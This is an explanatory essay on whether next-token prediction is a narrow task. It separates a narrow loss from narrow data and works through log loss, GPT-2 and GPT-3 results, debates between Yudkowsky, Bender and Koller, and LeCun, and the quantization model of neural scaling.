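# Narrow loss functions and broad training data: is next-token prediction a narrow task?

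## What are the two ways in which a training task can be narrow?

Machine learning is a way of building software in which engineers supply examples and a measure of error, and a computer adjusts a program, called a model, until the error is small. The model's behaviour depends on its parameters (θ), a list of numbers that ranges from millions in a small model to billions in a large one. Training is the search for values of θ that give a low error.

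Engineers have to settle two things before training can begin. One is the loss function, the formula that scores the model's output on a single training example; a worse output gets a higher score. The other is the training distribution, the range of examples the model trains on, with the frequency of each kind. Write ℓ for the loss function and D for the training distribution. Training then lowers the average

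L(θ) = E[ℓ(θ, x)], with x a random draw from D.

The E stands for expected value, which here means the model's average score over examples x drawn from D. Nobody can average over all of D in practice, so the computer uses a finite sample. *Theory of Deep Learning*, a set of lecture notes from Princeton University, calls the average over D the "expected loss" and the average over the sample the "training loss".

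The phrase "narrow training task" is ambiguous because it can refer to the loss, ℓ, or the data, D. A task has a narrow loss when ℓ is one simple formula that applies unchanged to every example, and it has narrow data when D covers few kinds of situation. Engineers can change ℓ or D while leaving the other alone, so a task can be narrow in one way without being narrow in the other.

Data can be more or less narrow, depending on how often each kind of input appears in D as well as on which kinds appear at all. The support of D is the set of inputs to which it gives a probability above zero. A corpus with one poem for every million chess games has poetry in its support, but the poems contribute almost nothing to the average loss, so they have almost no effect on what training changes.

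### Next-token prediction and log loss

The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that assigns probabilities to the possible next words, given the words before. Current models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Next-token prediction trains a model to assign a probability to each possible next token, given the tokens before it. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the correct next token at every position. The same model can also write text by repeatedly picking a token according to its probabilities and adding it to the end.

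The usual loss for this task is log loss, also called cross-entropy loss: minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually came next. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A true next token that had a probability of 0.5 costs 1 bit, and one that had a probability of 0.01 costs about 6.6 bits. Here is the sentence "The kettle is on the stove", with invented probabilities:

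| Text so far | True next token | Probability | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | kettle | 0.01 | 6.64 |
| The kettle | is | 0.25 | 2 |
| The kettle is | on | 0.125 | 3 |
| The kettle is on | the | 0.5 | 1 |
| The kettle is on the | stove | 0.5 | 1 |

The total is 13.64 bits, or about 2.7 bits per token. Halving the probability of a true token adds exactly one bit, and the loss grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The probabilities the model gave to wrong tokens affect the loss only by reducing the probability left for the true one.

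Scoring a text token by token is equivalent to scoring it as a whole. The five probabilities multiply to 1 in 12,800, which is the probability the model gave to the whole continuation after "The", and the base-2 logarithm of 12,800 is 13.64. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical treatment of the subject, makes the argument in reverse. It starts with a divergence (a measure of mismatch) between the distribution of whole sequences in the data and the distribution that the model defines, then breaks it into a sum of terms, one for each next token.

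Log loss is narrow in form because it has only one term, which contains nothing about grammar, arithmetic or any other subject. All of the subject matter comes from the training data, D.

Much of the work of building a language model involves changing D while keeping the formula constant. *Large Language Models* notes that developers of commercial models curate and filter web text, which shifts the data distribution. Jurafsky and Martin describe some of the filters, such as classifiers that score each document for quality, often by its resemblance to Wikipedia or books, and programs that delete duplicates. Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, often also changes D but not the formula. When the new data are instructions paired with good responses, engineers call it supervised fine-tuning. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training,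 and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) treats this as the same operation as pretraining, the first and largest training stage, because the model still predicts the next token, but on a much smaller and better corpus.

Changing D can change the task considerably. A model gets the lowest possible average log loss when its probabilities match the frequencies in D, so the best answer to the same question depends on where the examples came from. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a small language model trained only on transcripts of the game Othello, with no prior information about the rules or the board. A program generated the transcripts by choosing uniformly among the legal moves, so the best prediction gives every legal move equal probability. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that the model produces legal moves with over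 99% accuracy. If the training data instead consists of strong chess games, the best prediction matches what strong players tend to do, and a legal blunder is about as rare in the data as an illegal move. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) concludes that next-token training on such games does not allow a model to tell illegal moves from strategically bad ones.

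Neither model is trained to win. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) makes this contrast with AlphaZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind whose training rewards moves that win. The objectives differ, but the domain is still a board game.

### Four systems

The two senses of narrowness give four combinations, and there are real systems of each kind. Llama, in the right-hand column, is a family of language models from Meta.

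| | Narrow data | Broad data |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow loss** | A chess model that predicts the next character of game transcripts | Llama after pretraining, which predicts the next token of web text and other documents |
| **Broader loss** | A chess model that minimises next-token loss plus a loss for reading off the board | Llama's chat versions, after further training on human preferences |

The upper left cell comes from *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024). Its larger model has 50 million parameters and a vocabulary of 32 characters, just enough to write down a chess game. It was trained only to predict the next character, and it produces legal moves 99.8% of the time. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports that a chess model of this kind was trained on 16 million human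 games from the website Lichess, and Othello-GPT on 20 million synthetic games. Both datasets are large and nearly all of their games are different, but the data is narrow because each dataset covers only chess or only Othello.

Jurafsky and Martin describe typical corpora for the upper right cell, including Dolma, which has three trillion tokens from web pages, academic papers, code, books, encyclopedias and social media. The formula for scoring a model on such a corpus is the same as for the chess model. Only D and the model size it calls for have changed.

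The lower row is less clear-cut. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* compares four objectives for chess models. The simplest is next-token prediction. Another replaces the single true move with a target distribution over all the legal moves. The other two each add a second term to one of these objectives, the error of a simple read-out in recovering the board position from the model's internal activity. The second term makes the objective only slightly broader, and both terms are about chess.

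The chat models differ more. Jurafsky and Martin divide the training of current language models into three stages: pretraining, instruction tuning with the same cross-entropy loss, and preference alignment. In the last stage, each example has a context and two possible continuations, one labelled as accepted and the other as rejected, usually by a person. Training then pushes the model towards the accepted kind. Anything people care about in an answer, from accuracy to tone, can affect the label, so the objective is broader than log loss on a fixed text. The comparison with the cell above is not clean, however, because the last stage introduces new data as well as a new objective.

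### Inputs, outputs and roles

People often call a system narrow or general for reasons that concern neither ℓ nor D, such as the form of its inputs and outputs. A language model's inputs and outputs are all text, but almost any task can be expressed in text. Jurafsky and Martin show how to classify a review's sentiment by predicting a word. They write "The sentiment of the sentence … is:" and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. A model can likewise answer who wrote *The Origin of Species* by predicting "Charles" and then "Darwin". *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) rightly objects that calling such a system narrow because it "only does language" makes the idea of a single domain meaningless.

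A model can also produce text without being general. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interpret the European Union's AI Act but are not binding, describe two models that produce text and are trained using 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. One is trained on a broad range of natural language, and the guidelines class it as likely general-purpose. The other is trained specifically to transcribe speech. If that is all it can do competently, it is not general-purpose, although it passes the Commission's initial test of computing power and output type. The two models differ in the range of tasks they can perform, and the guidelines treat breadth of training data as evidence of that range. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the definition of a foundation model in California's SB 53 begins with training on a broad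 data set. Neither this definition nor the Commission's requires a complicated loss.

The role a system has in use is separate from how narrow its training was. A company can set a broadly trained model to answer questions about electricity bills. It usually does this with a system prompt, a text that the software places before the user's words and that, in Jurafsky and Martin's account, defines the model's task or role. Prompting doesn't change the model's parameters, so another company can use the same model to write code. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model covers this situation, since it applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market".

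*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* uses a different definition, under which a system is narrow relative to a setting if a human has to modify it from outside whenever the setting changes in a way that calls for different behaviour. By that standard, most large language models are narrow, however varied their training data. The distinction is worth naming, but it concerns how a system adapts after training and doesn't specify what the training covered.

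### Where definitions of general intelligence put generality

Two well-known definitions of intelligence place generality in the variety of situations a system can handle, and not in the complexity of its goal. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the informal idea of an ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They consider an agent π, which acts in an environment μ and receives a numerical reward from it. The agent's universal intelligence is

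Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ whose total reward cannot exceed 1.

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight in the sum. Nobody can compute K exactly, and Legg and Hutter offer the formula as a definition, not a practical test.

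Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, gets a very high V in chess and a low one in every other environment, so its Υ is very low. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude agent that keeps a table of which actions led to reward. In their framework, an agent's goal is always to maximise reward. They describe this goal as fixed in a narrow sense but flexible in a broader one, because the environment determines what earns reward. This is close to the distinction between ℓ and D, with "maximise reward" corresponding to the simple formula ℓ and the sum over environments to the varied data D.

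The parallel is incomplete because Υ measures what a finished agent can do, whereas D describes only what a model trained on. Chollet (2019) addresses this difference in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce as much skill as they like with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He focuses instead on generalization, the ability to handle situations that differ from earlier ones, and ranks it by degree. Local generalization covers new examples from a familiar distribution, such as unseen photographs for a program that sorts cats from dogs. Broad generalization covers a whole category of related tasks, including situations the system's makers did not foresee, such as a robot making coffee in a kitchen it has never entered. Extreme generalization extends to entirely new tasks that share only abstract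 features with earlier ones. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some scope of tasks, given its prior knowledge and experience.

Chollet's argument implies that broad training data alone does not establish general ability, since a model trained on a very wide D might have many skills learned from that data and little ability outside them. He raises the same objection to tests that simply add more tasks, because a longer list still measures skill as long as developers know the tasks in advance. Whether varied training data produces generalization beyond that data is an empirical question that the definitions cannot settle.

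### Why the distinction matters for safety proposals

Some proposals aim to make AI safe by giving each system a bounded task. The best-known is Eric Drexler's 2019 model of general capability as a collection of task-focused AI services. Anyone making such a proposal has to specify which part of the task is bounded. If a regulator required every system to have a single, simple training objective, both the chess-transcript model and Llama after pretraining would qualify, because both are trained only to lower the same log loss. A limit on the training distribution would distinguish them, whereas a limit on how Llama is used would leave its parameters, and whatever abilities they support, unchanged.

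## Is predicting the next token of internet text a narrow task?

By the definitions above, next-token prediction on internet text combines a narrow loss with broad data. People who argue about whether the task is narrow usually know this already. They want to know how much a system must be able to do to perform the task well, which the definitions don't answer. The mathematics of log loss gives part of the answer.

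### The distribution that minimises log loss

Take a single context c, which is the text so far. Let p(x|c) be the frequency with which token x follows c in D, known as the true conditional distribution, and let q(x|c) be the probability that the model gives to x. The model's average cost in that context splits into two parts:

−Σ p(x|c) log q(x|c) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of the true distribution, −Σ p log p. It does not depend on the model, and it is the loss that remains when the model's probabilities are exactly right. KL(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), which is the extra loss when the model's probabilities differ from the true ones.

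The divergence cannot be negative. For every positive number z, ln z ≤ z − 1, so summing over the tokens that occur after c gives Σ p ln(q/p) ≤ Σ p(q/p − 1) = Σ q − Σ p ≤ 0. The divergence is −Σ p ln(q/p), up to the base of the logarithm, so it is at least zero. It equals zero only when q = p for every token, so a model gets the lowest possible loss if and only if it matches the true conditional distribution.

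Suppose that in some corpus "The kettle is on the" continues with "stove" three times out of four and with "table" otherwise. Four possible models would have these average costs:

| Probability of "stove" | Probability of "table" | Average cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.94 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.67 |

The second model matches the corpus and has the lowest loss. The last one puts nearly all its probability on the more likely word and has a higher loss than a model that splits its probability evenly.

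The full training objective averages this cost over contexts, with each context weighted by P(c), its frequency in D:

L(θ) = Σ P(c) · [H(p) + KL(p‖q)], summed over all contexts c.

Apart from the model's own probabilities, the expression contains only p and P. Both are properties of the data, so the data determines which model minimises the loss.

A context c that never occurs has weight P(c) = 0, so the model's probabilities there have no effect on the loss. If the data contains only chess games, two models that agree on every game have equal losses, even if they give completely different answers to a question about kettles. A real model will still respond to such a question, but the loss doesn't determine how. The response depends on the model's architecture and on how training happened to extend the patterns in the data.

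Two further qualifications apply even inside the support. *When Is Next-Token Prediction Useful?* (2026) points out that a model in training is never given p(x|c) itself, only sampled continuations, and usually just one per context because most long passages occur only once. The same paper notes that people write in response to facts, intentions and events that the preceding text leaves out. For example, a nurse who writes "The patient's temperature this morning was" has read a thermometer. From the text alone, the best prediction is a spread of probability over plausible temperatures, which minimises the loss. A model can therefore predict text perfectly, as measured by log loss, and still lack a good deal of information about the case at hand.

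### Why a language model shares its minimum with supervised learners

In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) introduced OpenAI's GPT-2 and argued that text prediction should cover many tasks at once. In supervised learning, engineers collect inputs with correct outputs and score the model's outputs against them. Almost any task of this kind can be written as a single string of text. A translation example becomes the instruction "translate to french", followed by an English sentence and its French translation.

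Let the string have n tokens, s₁ to sₙ, with the French sentence starting after token k. The two objectives are then:

- language modelling: the sum of −log q(sᵢ | s₁ … sᵢ₋₁) for i from 1 to n
- supervised translation: the same sum for i from k + 1 to n

The supervised loss is the language-modelling loss evaluated only on the French part of the string. A model that matches the true conditional distribution at every position has the lowest possible average loss at every position, including the French ones, so it also minimises the supervised loss. The converse is false, because a model could be perfect on the French tokens and bad at predicting English sentences. On this argument, a language model has to do everything the supervised learner does, and more.

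The argument is valid, but it depends on the task occurring in the data. GPT-2's corpus, WebText, held about 8 million documents from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and nobody had formatted them as translation exercises. Radford and colleagues searched it and found demonstrations of translation. One news item quotes a politician's deleted post in French and then gives the English. In another document, a man says he hates the word "perfume" and prefers the French "parfum". These passages contain translations but no instruction to translate, so the model has to infer the task as well as perform it. Radford and colleagues called it "speculation" that a large enough model would begin to do this, and then tested the idea in experiments.

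For the two objectives to share a minimum, they must also use the same distribution of answers. The shared minimum is for the outputs that appear in D, which need not be correct. If writers on the web follow some question with the right answer 60% of the time and with a popular mistake 40% of the time, the best language model gives the mistake a probability of 0.4, while an examiner would want that probability to be zero.

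The argument also concerns only the minimum, not how training gets there. Radford and colleagues call their setup "slightly toy" and say the problem becomes whether the objective can be optimised to convergence in practice. In their preliminary experiments, sufficiently large language models did learn several tasks this way, but much more slowly than models with explicit supervision. GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, had not finished fitting WebText when they stopped training it. A limited model also has to predict worse in some contexts to predict better in others, and a task that is rare in D, like the poems among the chess games, contributes little to the average loss.

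GPT-2's results partly support the argument. On CoQA, a test of questions about a passage, it scored 55 on the F1 scale, which measures overlap with reference answers. It equalled or beat three of four baseline systems without using any of the test's roughly 127,000 training examples. It also set records on seven of eight language-modelling datasets without training on them. The exception was the One Billion Word Benchmark, where its loss was about one bit per word worse than the previous best. That benchmark's sentences are shuffled, which destroys any structure longer than a sentence. Radford and colleagues think the shuffling and the benchmark's size probably explain the result. The loss function was the same on all eight datasets, but the model did badly on the text that least resembled a web page.

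*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described GPT-3, a successor to GPT-2 with 175 billion parameters, and compared pretraining on text with multitask learning, in which engineers assemble a list of tasks by hand. The two most ambitious lists that Radford and colleagues knew of in 2019 had 10 and 17 entries. Brown and colleagues write that pretraining at a large enough scale appears to offer a "natural" broad distribution of tasks implicit in the text. The word is apt because nobody chose the tasks, but this also means that how often each task appears was left to the text.

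The resulting abilities are uneven. With examples of the task in its prompt, GPT-3 answered 71% of the questions in TriviaQA, a trivia test. It solved about 40% of one set of anagrams and 0.4% of a set of reversed words. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for these word puzzles and found mostly palindromes and trivial cases. They suspect that the model learns to solve such puzzles from the prompt, whereas it must have learned translation during pretraining. The shared-minimum argument does not predict either puzzle score, because it covers only tasks that the data contain and only a model that has reached the minimum. It also does not explain how training on an average builds separate abilities.

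### Breadth and difficulty

A task can be broad and easy, or confined to one subject and extremely hard. Predicting picture-book captions on a thousand subjects, for example, would be a broad task that takes little skill. By contrast, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can require more ability than writing it did. He is responding to the argument that, because humans wrote the internet, a system that learns to imitate it cannot become more able than humans.

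His simplest example is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes. Take the line "8633, 89, 97", and treat each number as one token. Whoever wrote it chose 89 and 97 and multiplied them. A model that reads from left to right sees the product first and has to predict a factor. If it gives equal probability to all 25 primes below 100, its loss on 89 is about 4.6 bits. A model that can factor 8633, and has noticed that the smaller prime comes first, has no loss on that token and can then get 97 by division. If the author had written "89, 97, 8633", predicting the predictable part of the line would have required only multiplication. The task is difficult because the result appears before the numbers that produced it.

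A home computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in an instant, but no publicly known method can recover them from the product in any reasonable time on existing machines. A model that cannot factor has a loss of about 3.3 bits per digit, or roughly 1,000 bits for the first prime. The true conditional distribution puts all of its probability on a single number, so H(p) is zero and the whole 1,000 bits is divergence, which the formula treats as avoidable. A corpus of only these lines would be about as narrow as data can be, but there would be no practical limit to how difficult the prediction task could be.

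More ordinary text has the same feature. Yudkowsky mentions the results sections of scientific papers, whose contents depend on how an experiment turned out and not on how clever the author was. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a newsletter post from 2026, gives an example that it credits to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in which doctors write up patients with a new disease they don't understand. A bat farmer comes in with a cough and later develops a fever, and the doctor records both. A model can predict "fever" with some success by association, because coughs and fevers often appear together in text. To do better, it needs something that works like a theory of the disease, which none of the doctors had. The post claims that a network does build such a theory at some point, but the example supports only the claim that the loss would reward it.

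Much of the criticism is about that difference. In the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one critic objects that we can infer very little about what a system will do from what a loss function "would like" it to do. Real models have limited size, data and computing time, and a model that never learns to factor can still reach a low average loss by predicting everything else well. Another commenter sees no reason to think that current architectures could ever come close to perfect prediction. Yudkowsky had already granted that GPT models obviously won't learn factoring for primes of any significant size.

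Yudkowsky had also called it a "naked mathematical truth" that the training task is harder than being a human. The critic replied that human brains also predict their sensory input, and that predicting the activity of a retina has no upper limit of difficulty either. Yudkowsky agreed that his statement would be false as a comparison of the two tasks in the abstract, and said he had meant that prediction can reward abilities beyond those of the people who wrote the text. The criticism doesn't refute that claim, but the claim can't be used to estimate how capable a particular model will be. It is also irrelevant to the task's breadth, which depends on what is in the corpus.

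*How LLMs are and are not myopic* gives two reasons to doubt that next-token prediction has a short horizon, even though each term in the loss concerns a single token. First, predicting the next move of a good chess player rewards looking several moves ahead, because the player did. Second, in a transformer, the architecture of most language models, the computation at later positions uses results from earlier ones, so training also adjusts the earlier computation to improve later predictions. This can make the prediction of the next token somewhat less accurate in exchange for better predictions of tokens further on.

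### The case that the task remains narrow

The best-known argument on the other side comes from Bender and Koller (2020), who claim in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning. By form they mean the observable side of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. By meaning they mean a relation between form and something outside language, above all what the speaker intends to communicate. A corpus contains only the form, so their argument applies however many subjects the internet covers.

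Bender and Koller illustrate this with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns of their conversation without seeing the islands. It then cuts the cable and answers one of them in the other's place. The octopus handles small talk well enough. But when a bear attacks the islander and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer, because it has never learned what the word "stick" refers to.

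The story combines two claims. The first is about behaviour, and says that the octopus will fail when something new comes up. That depends heavily on its data, which consist of one conversation between two people. The internet has plenty of text about bears, sticks and improvised weapons, and a model trained on it might give adequate advice. The second claim is that the octopus would not understand its own advice even if the advice were good. This claim follows from the definition of meaning, so no amount or variety of text affects it. *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the dispute, traces it to a 2018 Twitter discussion and says that the central claim has caused "outright confusion" as well as debate. I would guess that part of the confusion comes from mistaking the second claim for the first.

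Brown and colleagues raise different doubts about their own method. The objective weights every token equally, so a wrong digit in a drug dose can add no more to the loss than an unexpected adjective. It trains a model to predict, whereas a useful assistant might be better thought of as taking actions towards a goal. The text also comes without video or physical interaction, so the model lacks much context about the world. They noticed that GPT-3 had trouble with everyday physics, such as whether cheese will melt in a fridge. They conclude that pure prediction is likely to hit limits eventually and suggest adding images, human feedback and reinforcement learning. Developers have since added all three, which makes it harder to tell whether pure text prediction would have hit those limits.

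Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has expressed the strongest doubts. Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) reports that he left Meta to build what he calls world models at his own company, AMI, and that he considers large language models a dead end. In September 2026 he told an audience in Paris that these models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence (Alliancy, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*, 2026). A month later, in The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026), he said that language "turns out to be easy", unlike the real world. He grants that predicting the next word works very well for coding and mathematics. As evidence that the real world is harder, he says that no robot can do what a ten-year-old can, and that no car fully drives itself although teenagers learn to drive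 in hours.

LeCun also compares the amount of data a large language model trains on with the amount a child sees, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which he takes to be nearly all the public text on the internet. At about three bytes each, that is somewhat under 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes per second, for a total of roughly 115 terabytes. On these figures, a small child has taken in as much raw data through the eyes as the largest models take in from text.

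LeCun's arithmetic is correct, but it measures the volume of data rather than the usable information in it. Successive moments of vision are nearly identical, while a physics textbook summarizes centuries of observation in a few megabytes. The comparison does show that internet text is not vast next to ordinary experience, but LeCun's argument also requires that the missing part be impossible to recover from text, which the comparison doesn't show.

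LeCun does not object to prediction itself. His preferred design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, also learns by predicting, but it builds an internal representation of its surroundings instead of working out which word comes next. He wants to change D from text to the physical world, and to change ℓ so that it no longer scores exact tokens.

An older argument of his is that a model can drift away from its training data as it generates text. As a commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* explains it, a model learns to continue text that people wrote, but when it generates a long answer it has to continue its own. Each slightly odd token moves the context further from anything in the training data. In a chess commentary, a model might write that the queen was captured when it wasn't, then treat the error as true and go on to write nonsense. Another commenter answers that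 prompts are outside the training distribution too, and that models cope with them. Experiments can settle this disagreement, but the minimiser argument can't, because it doesn't cover contexts with zero weight in the loss.

### Levels of description

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks that much of this debate mixes up levels. Alexander (2026), in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, compares language models with people at four of them:

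| Level | Humans | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Outer optimisation | Evolution, which favours reproduction | AI companies, which seek profit |
| Learning process | Prediction of the next sensory input | Prediction of the next token |
| What learning produces | A model of the world | Probably a model of the world |
| Low-level mechanism | Odd geometric codes in neurons | Odd geometric codes in activations |

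Evolution selected people for reproduction, but somebody using the resulting brain to do a sum is thinking about arithmetic, not reproduction. Alexander argues that, similarly, a model shaped by next-token prediction need not work by looking up which token tends to follow which.

His main evidence is a study by researchers at Anthropic of how the company's model Claude predicts line breaks. A line break is a token, so predicting one is next-token prediction. The right prediction depends on how many characters the line already has. The researchers found that the model encodes this count as a position along a twisted curve in a six-dimensional space. It compares the count with the length of the line by an operation that amounts to rotating the curve, and neither the curve nor the rotation appears in the formula for log loss.

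The comparison with people is looser than the table suggests. It relies on predictive coding, the theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting its sensory input, and Alexander himself calls the analogy close but not exact. His argument about models doesn't depend on this comparison. It shows that training on a simple loss can produce a system with elaborate internal mechanisms, but whether that system is also general depends on its training data. Othello-GPT, which was trained on narrow data, contains a representation of the board but can only play Othello.

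### Disagreements about words and about facts

The participants use "narrow" to mean different things. For Radford and colleagues, a task is narrow if its data cover few tasks and domains, so predicting internet text is plainly not narrow. Bender and Koller object to the kind of evidence that text provides, however varied the text is. LeCun objects that text records only a thin and abstract part of the world. Someone could accept all three positions, and one commenter on Yudkowsky's post comes close. He expects language models to be a dead end but still calls the argument against a human ceiling a valid point.

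The dispute over whether giving the right answers amounts to understanding is largely about words. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* calls the distinction between the two purely philosophical once a system's answers match those of a person who understands. Bender and Koller would not accept this even if they agreed about every test score, because they define meaning by its connection to something outside the text.

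How much a learner can recover about the physical world from text is an empirical question, and the evidence has changed. The newsletter's author asked an old Llama model how many faces each half of a cube has after someone cuts it in two, and it answered three. He reports that newer models give the correct answer, which is six if the cut is parallel to a face. A single puzzle proves little, and newer models have had training beyond text prediction, so their success can't be attributed to text alone. A fair test of LeCun's claim would use a model trained only to predict text and ask it about things that no writer had already spelled out.

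## How does a single average loss train many different abilities?

A language model in pretraining gets one score, its average log loss over the whole corpus. The corpus may contain recipes, court judgments and computer programs, but the score doesn't separate them. Splitting the average by kind of text shows how much the model's skill at each kind affects the score.

### One generalist and many specialists

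Suppose that somebody sorts the documents of a corpus into kinds. Write π_k for the share of documents that belong to kind k, and P_k(x) for the probability of drawing document x from that kind alone. The probability of drawing x from the whole corpus is then

P(x) = Σ π_k P_k(x), summed over all kinds k.

We can compare two predictors on a document of kind k. The specialist handles only documents of this kind, and its probabilities match P_k exactly. The generalist is the ideal predictor described earlier, so its probabilities match P, and it is not given the document's kind.

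No term in the sum is negative, so P(x) is at least as large as any single term: P(x) ≥ π_k P_k(x). Taking minus the logarithm of both sides reverses the inequality:

−log P(x) ≤ −log P_k(x) + log(1/π_k)

The left side is the generalist's total loss on the document, and −log P_k(x) is the specialist's. The generalist's loss therefore exceeds the specialist's by at most log(1/π_k), however long the document is. If one document in a million is of kind k, the gap is at most log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits, which is 0.02 bits per token over a document of 1,000 tokens.

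Most of this cost falls on the opening tokens. The generalist's probability for the next token is a weighted average of the specialists' probabilities, and the weight on each kind is the probability that the document belongs to it, given the text so far. Before the first token, the weight on kind k is just π_k. Suppose that each token of the rare document is four times as probable under P_k as in the rest of the corpus:

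| Tokens read | Weight on kind k | Extra cost so far, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 19.0 |
| 15 | 0.999 | 19.9 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 19.9 |

After 15 tokens the generalist gives almost the same predictions as the specialist, and its total extra loss stops growing. Breadth therefore adds very little to an ideal predictor's loss. On a corpus of a million equally common kinds of document, the generalist's loss would be at most 20 bits per document higher than if each kind had its own specialist.

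A prompt can shift a real model towards one kind of text in a similar way. To get summaries of news articles from GPT-2, Radford and colleagues added "TL;DR:" after each article, an internet abbreviation that often comes before a summary. GPT-2's average score on ROUGE, which measures overlap with a reference summary, was 21.4 with this hint and 15.0 without it. Three sentences picked at random from the article scored 21.0, so the hint made GPT-2 write something like a summary but did not make it good at summarising.

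### Rare kinds of text barely affect the average

The bound of 20 bits applies to a predictor that has reached the minimum of the loss. For a model that hasn't, a different calculation matters. If all documents have the same length, the average loss per token is

L = Σ π_k L_k,

where L_k is the model's average loss per token on kind k. Take the same kind as before, with one document in a million, and suppose that the model does worse on it than the specialist by 1 bit per token. This is a serious failure. The model gives each true token about half the probability it should have, and over 1,000 tokens it loses 1,000 bits where the ideal generalist would lose 20. Yet L goes up by only a millionth of a bit per token. An improvement of 0.0001 bits per token on half of the corpus would lower L fifty times as much as mastering the rare kind.

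The factor π_k also affects how training changes the parameters. Each step uses the gradient of L to adjust the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. This gradient is the sum of the gradients of the L_k, each multiplied by π_k, so a rare kind contributes very little to it. Broad data therefore does not guarantee that a model will be equally good at everything in the data. A model can come very close to the best possible average loss and still be poor at thousands of things that its corpus contains.

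The calculation treats each kind of text as if a model learned it separately, but the kinds overlap. Arithmetic appears in recipes, invoices and physics papers, so a model may learn most of what it needs for a rare kind from common ones. To account for this overlap, a theory has to divide the corpus by the skills needed for prediction rather than by kind of document.

### The quantization model

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed a theory of this sort to reconcile two observations. Average loss falls smoothly as models and datasets grow, roughly as a power law, meaning in proportion to some fixed power of the size. But particular abilities sometimes appear quite suddenly.

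Their hypothesis has three parts:

- Prediction depends on a large set of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A model has either learned a quantum or not. Continuing the text "2534 + 7261 =" requires addition, for example.
- Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained model learns the most useful ones first.
- The frequencies with which prediction uses the quanta follow a power law.

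If we rank the skills from the most to the least used, the skill at rank k helps with a fraction p_k of predictions:

p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

Here α is a positive constant, and ζ(α+1) is the number that makes the fractions add up to 1. In the simplest version, each prediction depends on one skill. It costs b bits on average if the model lacks that skill and a bits if the model has it. A model with the first n skills then has the loss

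L_n = a + (b − a) · Σ p_k, summed over the skills k > n that it lacks.

For large n, the sum is close to the integral of k^−(α+1) from n to infinity, divided by ζ(α+1). The integral is n^−α/α, so the avoidable part of the loss, L_n − a, is proportional to n^−α. The model learns each skill all at once, but there are so many small drops in the loss that the average looks smooth.

For language models, Michaud and colleagues estimated α at about 0.083. At that value, halving the avoidable loss takes about 4,200 times as many skills. The formula also implies that a skill used once in a million predictions ranks about 33,000th by frequency of use, and that all rarer skills together account for roughly 40% of use. Rare skills as a group therefore have a large effect on the average loss, even though each one has very little. This is one way a model trained on a single average could keep acquiring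 new abilities long after it has learned the common ones.

If every skill takes up C parameters, a model with N parameters has room for about N/C skills, and its avoidable loss is proportional to N^−α. The theory also assumes that a model needs a minimum number of examples, τ, to learn a skill. A dataset of M examples contains about M·p_k uses of skill k, so if τ were 100, a model would need a dataset of 100 million examples to learn a skill used once in a million. The last skill learned is the one for which M·p_k = τ, so the number of skills learned, n, is proportional to M^(1/(α+1)), and the avoidable loss to M^(−α/(α+1)).

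### How well the quantization model has held up

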